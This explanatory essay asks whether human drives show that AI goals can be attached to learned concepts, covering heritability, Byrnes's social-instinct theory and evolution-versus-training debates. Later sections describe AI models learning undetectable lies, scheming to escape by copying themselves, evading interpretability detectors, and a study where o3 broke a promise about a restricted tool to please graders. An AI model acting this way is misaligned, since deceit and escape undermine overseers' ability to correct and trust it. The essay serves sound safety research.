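Suppose nobody in a village is born liking chilli. Genes make a chilli meal worth 2 to half of the villagers and 6 to the other half. Everyone starts with a learned value of 0 and learns at a rate of 0.5, as in the cake example. The two groups value chilli at 1 and 3 after one meal, and at 2 and 6 after many.

We can measure these differences by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The genetic difference produces a variance of 1 after the first meal and 4 after many meals. If chance events add a variance of 1 at both points, heritability rises from 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, even though every villager's liking for chilli is learned. Heritability among adults would also be 80% in a second village where genes directly wired in values of 2 and 6, so we could not tell the two villages apart with a twin study of adults.

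Heritability can also change when neither the genes nor the learning process does. Suppose that half of the families in the first village, regardless of their genes, never serve chilli. Ignoring chance events, the adults' values would be:

| | Genes that make a meal worth 2 | Genes that make a meal worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Family serves chilli | 2 | 6 |
| Family never serves chilli | 0 | 0 |

The total variance is now 6. Genes alone account for 1, or about 17%, and what the family serves accounts for 4, or about 67%. The rest comes from the two in combination, because the genes make no difference to people who never taste chilli. If every family served chilli, genes would account for all of the variance.

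A small effect of family upbringing in twin studies is weak evidence about the effect of culture, because twins usually grow up in the same country and researchers usually compare them with other twins from that country. If all the families serve chilli, the study cannot measure the effect of serving it. The Tsimane' are more informative than twins here because they had little experience of harmony, so researchers can see what listeners are like without it.

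Low heritability can be just as misleading. Genes make people grow two feet, but the number of feet a person has is barely heritable, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions are due to accidents. Likewise, a drive that genes specify exactly would have a heritability of zero if it were equally strong in everyone.

Miller's evidence makes some versions of the learning view very unlikely, namely those in which everyone starts with the same rewards and the same ability to learn, and upbringing produces all the differences between people. Miller also notes that many heritable traits appear only at puberty or when people become parents. Byrnes agrees that innate rewards change during life, as the sex drive does, and his theory allows genes to keep affecting development after birth.

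Miller also wants to know which problems a value evolved to solve, and thinks that calling a value "learned" can discourage people from asking. Knowing how heritable a value is doesn't explain why it evolved, or how it develops within one lifetime, which is Turner's question.

### One social circuit, two kinds of person

In the chilli example, genes changed how strongly people liked the same thing. Byrnes's theory of social instincts suggests that a small innate difference could also change what people come to want. He thinks compassion and the wish for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, even though one circuit in his theory produces both.

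His explanation is that the circuit is active at different times in different people. He describes Phoebe, who hardly reacts when she sees a person out of the corner of her eye or overhears a distant conversation, but reacts strongly when someone makes eye contact with her or speaks to her. The people she reacts to are usually thinking about her, so she learns mainly to want others to be pleased with her.

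A simplified formula illustrates this: reward = f × a × p, where f is friendship, a is arousal and p is the other person's pleasure. Suppose that each week Phoebe sees a happy friend across a room 20 times and talks with one 10 times, with f = 1 and p = 5. If her arousal is 0.1 at a distance and 1 in conversation, she receives a reward of 10 from seeing friends across the room and 50 from talking with them. Sam sees happy friends across a room just as often, but his arousal is 1 in both situations, and he has only two conversations a week because he finds them tiring. He receives 100 from seeing friends across the room and 10 from talking with them. Phoebe therefore learns mostly to seek approval, and Sam learns mostly to care whether his friends are happy.

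Nobody has tested this idea. Byrnes tentatively predicts that people who are not easily aroused, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, will want status more relative to their compassion, but he says that other factors could hide the effect. The explanation also assumes that people generalise from the situations in which they receive the reward. If Phoebe learned that other people's happiness was good in general, her conversations would make her compassionate too.

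Byrnes conjectures that the same idea applies to autism. Many autistic people seem to him to have an especially weak wish to be admired but fairly typical compassion. He suggests that they become aroused easily, so they respond to people at a distance but find eye contact and direct attention overwhelming. If they avoid such attention, the circuit would rarely reward them for being liked.

Research on social motivation in autism does not clearly support this. In 2012 Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life and therefore get less practice at it. Byrnes's conjecture instead attributes the avoidance to excessive arousal and leaves compassion largely intact. In 2019 Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar questioned whether autistic people lack social motivation. They argued that researchers often mistake behaviour such as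 avoiding eye contact for a lack of interest in people, and cited autistic people who say they want friends.

Many autistic people describe eye contact as overwhelming, which fits part of Byrnes's account, but this doesn't show that they care less about approval. Some say they work hard to hide their differences so that others will accept them. They may do this to avoid bullying rather than because they enjoy being admired, but their effort is still a reason to doubt any general claim that autistic people have a weak wish for approval.

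### How tightly does a drive constrain its target?

People can satisfy hunger with a wide range of tastes. They can even come to enjoy a pain signal, such as the burn of chilli, if it regularly accompanies a good meal. But the body keeps monitoring its energy intake, and someone who ate only chilli would stay hungry. Culture can therefore change which flavours people like much more easily than it can change their need for nourishing food.

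The targets of sibling aversion seem to vary more than those of hunger, because everyone has different siblings, but the rule that selects them may be stricter. If Wolf was right about minor marriages in Taiwan, a girl who grew up with a boy became less attracted to him even though both families wanted their marriage to succeed. Custom determined which boy she lived with, but her family's approval could not easily reverse the effect of living with him. Social reward seems to affect this aversion much less than it affects food preferences, although evidence from the kibbutzim suggests that the aversion is not very strong.

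The wish for status seems to limit what people pursue less than other drives do. People in 14 nations largely agreed about what earns status, but their agreement could come from shared needs rather than from the drive itself. People everywhere need protection, help and healthy companions, so they tend to admire those who meet these needs, and anyone who wants admiration learns to meet them too. When a group admires something else, people who want status can learn to pursue that instead. A teenager whose friends are impressed by reckless driving may drive recklessly to win their admiration, just as another teenager may train as a lifeguard to be admired.

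## Is the human brain proof that goals can be pointed at learned concepts?

A teenager who drives recklessly to impress his friends could be seen as a success or a failure. He has come to care what a few particular people think of his driving, which no gene could describe. But his wish for status may get him killed, even though that wish presumably evolved because it helped his ancestors survive and have children.

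People who cite the brain as proof that goals can be pointed at learned concepts are usually thinking of the fact that he cares about his friends' opinion at all, while those who cite it as a warning are thinking of the crash. The claim that the brain is proof can mean at least four things, which the table lists from most evidence to least.

| Claim | What it means | What it would require in the case of friendship |
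|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some learned concepts become goals | Somebody wants a friend to be well for the friend's own sake |
| Reliability | Genes reliably bring this about for a given kind of concept | Nearly everyone comes to care about some friend |
| Match | The resulting goals are the ones that natural selection favoured | People want from friendship whatever made it useful to their ancestors' genes |
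| Choice | A designer could choose the concept in advance | Someone could decide, before a mind had learned anything, that it would care about friends |

An existence proof is a single working case that shows something is possible, so no number of failures can refute it. It is also hard to deny that human goals can be pointed at learned concepts, given how many people refuse the experience machine or an addictive drug.

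### The case for an existence proof

Turner and Pope argued in 2022 that AI researchers had neglected this evidence. People care about real things outside themselves, such as their families and sometimes animals, so some mechanism must produce that caring. This mechanism certainly exists, whereas many theories about AI describe agents that nobody has built. The argument supports the claim that goals can be pointed at learned concepts and gives researchers a reason to look for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how reliable the mechanism is.

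Byrnes made a narrower argument in December 2025. He writes in *Reward Function Design* that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions do not produce ruthless, power-seeking agents. A companion essay, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, adds that the human reward function leads to compassion and respect for norms "at least, sometimes". He also allows that there may be no reward function that would make an AI care about people.

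Some people have little compassion. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment is hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to very weak rewards for approval and sympathy. If he is right, kindness depends heavily on innate rewards, and growing up among kind people is not enough to produce it. These cases also show that genes do not produce compassion in everyone. Even an agent that is not ruthless may not care about the particular thing its designer had in mind.

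### Sweetness, sex and squirrels

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the opposite lesson. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, yet it produced people who want sweet food, sex and art, and who use contraception. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a creature that cared only about reproducing would still eat, because it knew it had to, but would not invent condoms or cookies.

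Yudkowsky and Soares explain the mismatch in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that understood winter could store nuts as part of a plan to survive and mate in spring. But squirrels had to get through winters before any of them could plan this way, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. Beavers follow a similarly crude rule, blocking holes when they hear running water but ignoring visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

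Similarly, our ancestors had to eat long before anyone had a concept of nutrition, and it was easier for genes to connect a reward to the taste of sugar than to that concept. People have since invented sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists sucralose as one of the book's examples.

These examples are strong evidence against the match claim, but they have little bearing on the other claims, because innate circuitry detects sweetness directly, without a learned concept. Love of one's children is a better test, since a parent has to learn who the child is.

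Soares considers this test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He agrees that people care about their children, but doubts that they care about their children's genomes. If your children could move their minds into silicon, you probably wouldn't feel that you had lost almost everything you valued about them. He also asks whether you would agree to die now if your atoms became a machine that spread your genes as effectively as possible, an offer few people would take. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander similarly writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* that he wants children but doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

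One side is therefore often asking whether genes lead people to care about a learned concept, while the other is asking whether that concept was the one selection favoured.

| What people want | Do genes reliably bring this about? | Does it match what selection favoured? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet food | Yes, but through a sensory cue | Not when sugar is plentiful |
| Their children's welfare | In most parents | Largely, though parents care about the child and not the genes |
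| Their friends' good opinion | In most people | Often, but not when friends admire reckless driving |
| The spread of their own genes | No | Yes |

Turner, Pope and Byrnes mostly discuss the middle column, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss the last one, so both sides can be right. A reader of Soares's essay noted that evolutionary psychologists had settled the question about fitness long before. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that animals have many separate adaptations for things that usually go with fitness, such as food, mates and kin, rather than trying to maximise fitness itself.

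Soares separates this mismatch from the more controversial claim that a similar mismatch between people and a powerful AI would be disastrous. He argues that two goals that agree in ordinary conditions can diverge widely when someone pursues one to an extreme. We know from sugar and contraception that a mismatch occurred, but we can't tell from them how much harm a different mismatch would do.

### Is a large population a success?

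Cannell rejects the premise that evolution failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, so he thinks it does not matter that people don't think about fitness. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts the human score above 10,000. He argues that if growing intelligence had broken the link between people's goals and reproduction, people would have stopped having children and died out.

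Critics replied that Cannell was using the wrong measure of success. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. One reader described a gene that helps its carriers reproduce but slightly lowers everyone's number of offspring as it spreads. If each animal has a single parent and x is the share of the population that carries the gene, carriers have 1.2 − 0.3x offspring on average and others have 1.1 − 0.3x.

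| Share with the gene | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.2 | 1.1 | Grows by 10% per generation |
| Half | 1.05 | 0.95 | Stays the same |
| Almost all | 0.9 | 0.8 | Shrinks by 10% per generation |

Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until nearly every animal has it, and then the species dies out. The gene is completely successful when measured by relative frequency, even though the population ends up at zero.

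Cannell thought this example counted against his critics. He didn't think a measure captured what evolution does if it gave a gene the highest score for wiping out its species, and he argued that competition between groups and species works against such genes. The reader replied that this competition is much weaker than competition between genes within a population. The reader also objected that no process can ever miss its target if you choose the target after seeing an extreme outcome.

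The critics have the better argument about what selection favours, since the harmful gene in the example spreads even as the population collapses. By their measure, people do poorly, because many who could raise more children choose not to. According to a comment on *The evolution argument sucks*, humans have done far better than chance but far worse than the best possible, so whether to call this "aligned" or "misaligned" is a matter of interpretation.

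But neither score measures what people want. A population can grow because its members want food, warmth, sex and company, even if no one wants it to grow. Cannell's figures therefore support the match claim only if it is about results rather than goals. He mentions some people who seem to have pursued something close to fitness, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, but they are not typical.

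### Is evolution the wrong comparison?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that comparing evolution with AI training is misleading. Evolution shapes goals only indirectly, through genes that build a brain with certain rewards and ways of learning. The brain then forms its goals from experience. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. AI training is more like learning within one lifetime, because it changes the system's own connections.

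The human taste for ice cream doesn't show how a single learner's goals hold up in new surroundings. The usual story is that evolution trained people in one environment and they then misbehaved in another, but Pope points out that no individual lived through this change. Our ancestors learned what to like from the foods around them, and people today learn to like ice cream by eating it, so they are separate learners with different experiences.

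According to a comment on *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope also argues that people do not value fitness itself because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have favoured those who valued it. It also could not correct a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. The developers of an AI, by contrast, can expose it to human values during training and correct it when it goes wrong.

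If Pope is right, contraception tells us little about whether a designer could choose a goal in advance. But removing evidence against the choice claim is not the same as supplying evidence for it. There are also several answers to his argument:

- **Values also depart from reward within one lifetime.** Avoiding an addictive drug is one example. Pope accepts that people do not simply maximise reward, but he thinks their values stay fairly close to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them.
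- **Correction may come too late.** A developer can correct only the behaviour that appears during training. Byrnes notes that some plans, such as an AI's plan to copy itself out of a laboratory, would do their damage before any correction could arrive.
- **The differences may make matters worse.** In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution had to work through a small genome. They suspect that this helped to make people kind. Looking friendly was useful, and the simplest way for genes to produce someone who looked friendly was to produce a real friend. AI training can store vast numbers of separate patterns, so it has less need of such a shortcut.

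The suggestion about the genome is speculative, and Byrnes's account of compassion does not depend on it. Still, the suggestion shows that a difference between evolution and AI training does not by itself make the comparison reassuring. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepts most of that essay's facts about evolution, and agrees that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but still considers natural selection a reasonable analogy.

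In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character objects that engineers constantly train systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that training can never produce what it aims at. However, a system could do a task well while having any of many different goals, and the same problem arises when we try to judge people.

### Do people only seem to follow their values?

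We infer what people value largely from what they do. If you visit a sick friend, we conclude that you care about your friend, so of course your behaviour fits the values we attribute to you. Some critics therefore think that arguments based on how well people live up to their values are circular.

Watching people for longer may not solve the problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong studied how a computer might infer preferences from behaviour. People make mistakes, so the computer has to work out both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that observing behaviour cannot settle this when we do not know how rational the person is. In an extreme case, someone who always takes the best step toward a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always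 takes the worst step. Less extreme cases are quite plausible. For example, you may visit your friend because you care, or because you want people to admire you and wrongly believe that someone is watching.

People can also be wrong about themselves. Concern for a friend may feel unconditional only because the conditions it depends on have never changed.

This objection defeats the argument that people must be well aligned because they do what they value. It weakens the reliability claim less, because we sometimes have a standard independent of the behaviour we are trying to explain. For example, researchers know which species raised a lamb, whatever the lamb does later. People could also have turned out to follow their stated values much less closely, or to be kind only when someone could punish them for being unkind.

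One participant in the debate suggested a stricter test, asking what someone who understood the innate reward system 100,000 years ago would have predicted. That person would probably have predicted that people would care about their children and their group, and would want revenge. A correct prediction would be good evidence because it would not rely on interpreting behaviour afterwards. But nobody made one, and people easily overestimate what they could have predicted once they know the answer.

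### What do evolution's many attempts imply?

The human brain shows that a working design for pointing goals at learned concepts exists, but not that someone with only a few attempts would find one. Natural selection acted on countless variations in innate circuitry. Suppose that a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a workable drive to care about others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 99% for 5,000 attempts but only 1% for ten. With enough attempts, we should expect some caring animals even if each attempt was very unlikely to work.

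Cannell also notes that the mechanisms that keep people's goals on track fail in many individuals, which makes no difference to evolution as long as the species survives. Someone who could not recover from a single failure would need a much more reliable method.

Humans might also be an unusually lucky case. Cannell concedes that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing and died out, only the exceptions would be around to discuss it. He argues that we should then expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs, and we do not. But ruins would also be missing if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build anything, so their absence is weak evidence about how often intelligent species die out this way.

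A designer has a better chance than these odds suggest, because a designer can study a brain that already works and need not make changes at random. Evolution also needed its many attempts only to find the circuits. Alexander writes that evolution got "one chance" to set his values, when it created him. The same is true of every child, and most children do come to care about someone. This is one of the best arguments for the reliability claim, although nearly all of these children grow up with the kind of care, company and bodily needs that their ancestors had.

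Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution itself, if it started again from something like a jellyfish, would almost certainly not produce human values. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that kindness began as a side effect when our ancestors used their own brains as models to predict one another's behaviour, and some of the feelings they imagined in others became their own. Aliens who were better at mathematics might instead have evolved to care only about relatives, in exact proportion to shared ancestry. They admit that the true history is probably more complicated, but they are right that other animals evolved differently. Lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

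They also see the variation in people's values as a bad sign, because an engineer wants the same result every time. A more optimistic view is that variation leaves room for improvement. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people takes about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, more might achieve a great deal. But the person choosing would have to tell kind people from those who only act kindly when watched.

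### Has anyone chosen a target in advance?

Nobody chose to make humans care about friends, so human evolution provides no direct evidence for the choice claim. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what animals experienced, such as those on lambs raised by goats and monkeys that learned to fear toy snakes.

In both cases, the researchers relied on a drive the animals already had and could attach it only to certain targets, which for the monkeys did not include flowers. The Taiwanese families who arranged minor marriages had even less control, because raising the couple together seems to have weakened the attraction the families wanted.

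A designer who understood an innate circuit and controlled the learner's experience could therefore probably choose some of the circuit's targets. Choosing any concept first and then building a circuit to match it is much harder, and no animal experiment has attempted it.

Selecting learners by their behaviour might not be enough either. A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* warned that many different sets of values could lead to equally good behaviour under the conditions of selection. A learner that then pursued one of these sets as far as possible could produce a result that is terrible by the standards of another. A collaborator of Pope's replied that they wanted to understand how values form in enough detail to produce the intended ones deliberately, rather than imitate evolution and hope for the best. Byrnes's unconfirmed circuit for compassion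 is one attempt at such an explanation.

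## Could an AI's goals be attached to its concepts in the same way?

If Byrnes is right about compassion, copying it in an AI would require a reward that depends partly on what the AI is thinking, just as the mere thought of a distant friend in pain can make you feel bad. In most AI systems that learn from reward, the reward depends only on what the system does and what happens as a result.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied behaviour and disregarded thoughts. A program rewarded for winning at Go has one, and so does a chatbot that learns from human ratings, because the scoring program scores only the chatbot's answers, not its internal activity. Rewards that depend on thoughts are rare in AI, though some programs receive a curiosity reward for whatever is new to them.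 Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align, so it also matters which thoughts the reward depends on.

### Learning not to get caught

Suppose developers want an AI to be honest, and punish it whenever they catch it lying. An undetected lie brings a reward of 5, a detected lie −20, and honesty 0. If the developers detect half of the AI's clumsy lies, a clumsy lie brings an average reward of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20), or −7.5. If they detect only 2% of its subtle lies, a subtle lie brings an average of 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−20), or 4.5. The AI learns to give up clumsy lies and tell subtle ones, because the reward function can punish only the lies the developers detect.

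Byrnes expects small lapses of this kind to grow into scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. His main example is an AI that secretly copies itself onto the internet. An escaped copy with money and computing power could help the original achieve almost any goal.

Developers could set traps, offering the AI fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks traps are a useful check but would not change what the AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times. If a riot left the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner would escape, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him wanting to be free.

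Another hope is that an AI will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn exceptions of this sort, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He concedes that AI assistants could help supervisors catch more violations and limit how far a system drifts, but some violations would still go uncaught and benefit the system.

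Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because learning from reward often misses the most rewarding strategy. For example, an AI that never tried a subtle lie would not learn that it would be rewarded for one.

### Do present models learn what the grader wants?

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, recently tested part of this argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. A grader is a person or program that scores a model's work. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

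Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through further training. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages that described invented facts as true, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact style of Python code, while a second authority (the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation) favors ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse.

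The conflict between authorities is essential. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might assume that users shared it and write comprehensions to please them. The researchers measured:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the other authority prefers them)

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both authorities and negative for one that sided against the grader.

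The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training on difficult tasks, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. In another test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. A test involving falsified reports to regulators gave a similar result.

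To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat for reward had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap was for the authority it had been trained to please.

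These results support Byrnes's claim that rewarding behaviour can teach a system to care about the wrong thing. Nobody told o3 to follow its grader's preferences, but training made its behaviour depend increasingly on what the grader rewards. The test does not show that o3 wanted to escape or deceive anyone. It also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, and it does not cover o3 after safety training.

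### Are language models a different case?

Byrnes applies his argument mainly to a future "brain-like" AI that would learn most of its abilities through reward. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and he thinks this is why they behave, at least to some extent, as if they had human social drives. In his view, a brain-like AI would have no wish for approval unless its programmers wrote one into the reward function.

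He also guesses that language models will stop improving before they can do everything people can. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), he acknowledged that they had not stopped yet, and they have continued to improve rapidly since. But his worry does not depend entirely on this guess, because he also expects reward to play a growing part in training language models and to dilute what they learned by imitation. The rise in o3's grader gap is some evidence for this.

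A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) defends the opposite view. The commenter argues that people lived beside slaves for most of history without much compassion for them, and that concern for distant strangers spread partly through argument and culture. If so, much of morality is learned, and a language model can learn it from text. The commenter would rather be ruled by a being with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen person.

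Byrnes replied that today's language models are "basically fine", but that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are more aggressive and willing to bend rules. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thinks he separates the two kinds of AI too sharply. Some language models are already trained with rewards based on written principles that another model interprets, so their developers also have to decide what to reward.

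### Could a reward read an AI's thoughts?

To copy the brain more closely, developers would have to detect a concept such as "this person is suffering" inside an AI and use the concept's activity to calculate the reward. Byrnes calls this "interpretability-in-the-loop training" in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Interpretability is the study of what the activity inside a model stands for.

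Many safety researchers oppose the idea. Yudkowsky has warned that punishing an AI for bad thoughts you can detect partly trains it to have bad thoughts you can't detect. Developers would then lose a way to check on it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

Brains have a mild version of this problem, since people can avoid the pain of sympathy by thinking about something else. But brains may be partly protected from the more serious version. On Byrnes's account, concepts form mainly through prediction, so a painful thought becomes less appealing without the brain necessarily learning to disguise it. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay asks whether developers could protect an AI similarly by blocking some of the corrections that training makes, or whether the AI would still learn to evade the detector indirectly.

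*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that researchers should study the technique even if leading companies should not yet use it. It adds that companies would have to rebuild much of their training software, which they are unlikely to do without large gains. *Intentional Design*, from the company Goodfire, proposes steering a model while it learns, so that developers have more control over training. It compares current methods, in which developers train a model, test it and try again, to guesswork. The proposal is a research goal and does not show that anyone can safely reward an AI for its thoughts.

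### Giving a concept value directly

Developers might not need to copy the brain's reward system. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes proposed waiting until an AI had learned the concept "human flourishing", finding the activity that stands for it, and editing the AI so that this activity had very high valence.

He compares the result to a teenager whose idol announces that the moon is wonderful. The teenager might start collecting moon-themed cards, dream of becoming an astronaut, and be horrified by a villain's plan to blow up the moon. The teenager's new feeling about the moon changes which plans are appealing, even though it makes little sense to call the moon itself good or bad.

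On this model, the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose "human flourishing" has a valence of 10 and everything else has 0. If flourishing makes up 60% of the thought "I'll cure malaria", that thought has a valence of 6. "I'll recharge my batteries" has 0, but "I'll recharge my batteries so that I can cure malaria" might have 3. An AI that always thought this far ahead could look after itself, but a real one would probably need to value useful steps like recharging directly, and might then come to care about them at the expense of flourishing.

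Byrnes raises other problems with the plan. If programmers look for whatever is active when people in videos say "human flourishing", they may find the concept of someone saying those words. They would also have to make the edit after the AI understood flourishing but before it could resist. And an AI devoted to human flourishing might stop people from changing themselves so much that they no longer matched its concept of a human.

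The concept "I am being helpful" would be even harder to find, because programmers would have to identify times when the AI was sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would not show whether it was sincere or pretending.

Byrnes does not expect the AI to deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, just as someone who loves the moon would not want to be fooled into thinking that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. A commenter pointed out that people deceive themselves all the time. Byrnes called the plan the least bad one he knew, and has since become more pessimistic about it. No animal has ever had such a motivation, so there is little experience to help predict what the AI would do.

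### Should reward keep reshaping desires?

Even if developers gave an AI a good desire, they would still have to decide whether later rewards could change it. An AI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but its developers could limit changes to its desires.

If an AI's desires keep changing, they will increasingly fit the reward function, including its flaws. An AI that gets reward from human praise might eventually learn to threaten people until they praise it. If its desires stop changing, they will rest on concepts that it formed early, and those concepts may shift as it learns more. Suppose an AI wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious believer. Talking this person out of their faith might fit one part of the AI's concept of helpfulness but conflict with another. New technology could produce many stranger cases.

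Byrnes thinks this problem is easy to underestimate. When you ask whether some future would count as human flourishing, you imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good to you. These innate reactions help you extend the concept to new cases. An AI without them would have only its learned associations, and could extend those in ways that people would find obviously wrong.

Stopping at the right moment might not avoid both problems, because the AI may learn the bad desire first. Byrnes suspects that "seem honest" is easier to learn than "be honest", since people's immediate responses depend on how you come across.

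Brains limit some changes, for example by letting certain predictors learn only under particular conditions. People also deliberately avoid experiences that would change what they want, such as taking addictive drugs. But innate circuits keep reacting throughout life, so people can think about an unfamiliar moral problem until they develop a feeling about it.

Neither method is reliable. A phobia can persist through thousands of harmless encounters, because the fear itself makes each encounter feel dangerous. And when innate circuits do keep correcting desires, people may become addicted or come to enjoy power over others.

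In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes corrects his earlier explanation of why he would refuse to destroy a planet of distant aliens for a trivial benefit. He had overemphasized the limits on learning, which alone can produce phobias and caution but not kindness. He now thinks the crucial point is that the reward responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy.

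If he had to choose, he would mostly let desires keep changing, as they do in people. He hopes that an AI with foresight would protect the values most important to it. But an AI that started with bad values could protect those too, by avoiding whatever might correct them.

### What designers have that genes lacked

Designers have some advantages over genes, but an AI would also grow up and live in very different conditions from a child.

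| | Genes building a brain | Designers building an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a concept | Rely on cues that innate circuits can detect | Can search the trained system and label what they find |
| Giving it value | Work through rewards | Can also edit its value directly |
| Choosing role models | Have little control | Could choose whose approval the AI wants |
| The learner's early life | A human body and a long childhood | No human body, and learning at a different speed |
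| The learner's power | Similar to that of the people around it | Possibly much greater than anyone's |
| Changing itself | Very difficult for a person | Possibly easy for a program |
| Number of attempts | Many generations | Perhaps only a few before a serious failure |

The advantages may be smaller than they look. Byrnes suggests two main ways to label an AI's concepts of human emotions. The AI could have similar emotions and find the concepts the way he thinks the brain does, or programmers could show it videos of people and find the concepts inside it. He leans toward the second, but the labels could become outdated as the AI's concepts changed.

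Designers could also try to remove spite by making the AI treat everyone as a friend. But if an AI needs to feel an emotion to recognise it in others, removing spite could make it worse at understanding people. Byrnes is unsure whether the AI would need a little spite during training.

### Would a wish for approval make an AI kind?

An AI motivated only by compassion might put everyone on a heroin drip, because it would care only about how people felt. Byrnes thinks most people avoid such conclusions partly because they also want approval, which leads them to respect others' wishes and take pride in following norms. He has several doubts about giving an AI a drive for approval.

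One problem is that approval may keep people honest only while they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A very powerful AI could plan lies that nobody would discover. If it wanted admiration above all, it might alter people's brains so they admired it more.

But he observes that people also want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character. He also dislikes lying even when the listener wouldn't mind, yet he will disagree with someone in public even if they think less of him for it. He concludes that what he cares about is being an honest person, and that this kind of pride could survive a large difference in power, but only if it developed in the right way.

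His examples do not settle this, because he learned to be honest among people who could catch him lying. In December 2025 he said his biggest concern was that human social drives might work well only in someone who lives at human speed, in a human society, among others of similar power. An AI might need these conditions for its whole life, not just during training.

We also don't know whom the AI would care about. People's innate detectors respond to faces and voices, but people still disagree about whether to care about flies. An AI might ignore human suffering, as most of us ignore the welfare of bacteria. It might also spend resources on trying to make teddy bears happy.

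Byrnes therefore looks for a way to produce pride in honesty without relying mainly on praise. Someone can become a proud wine expert because their friends admire wine experts. But a person who simply loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers, and then take pride in resembling them. Byrnes hopes an AI that disliked being confused could similarly come to admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride in telling the truth. It could then give people advice on how to deal with dangerous AI, even advice they disliked.

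This is his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail. He has not worked out exactly how enjoyment turns into pride, even in people. The balance would also be delicate, since an AI might take control to protect the future if it cared about it too much, or give poor advice if it cared too little.
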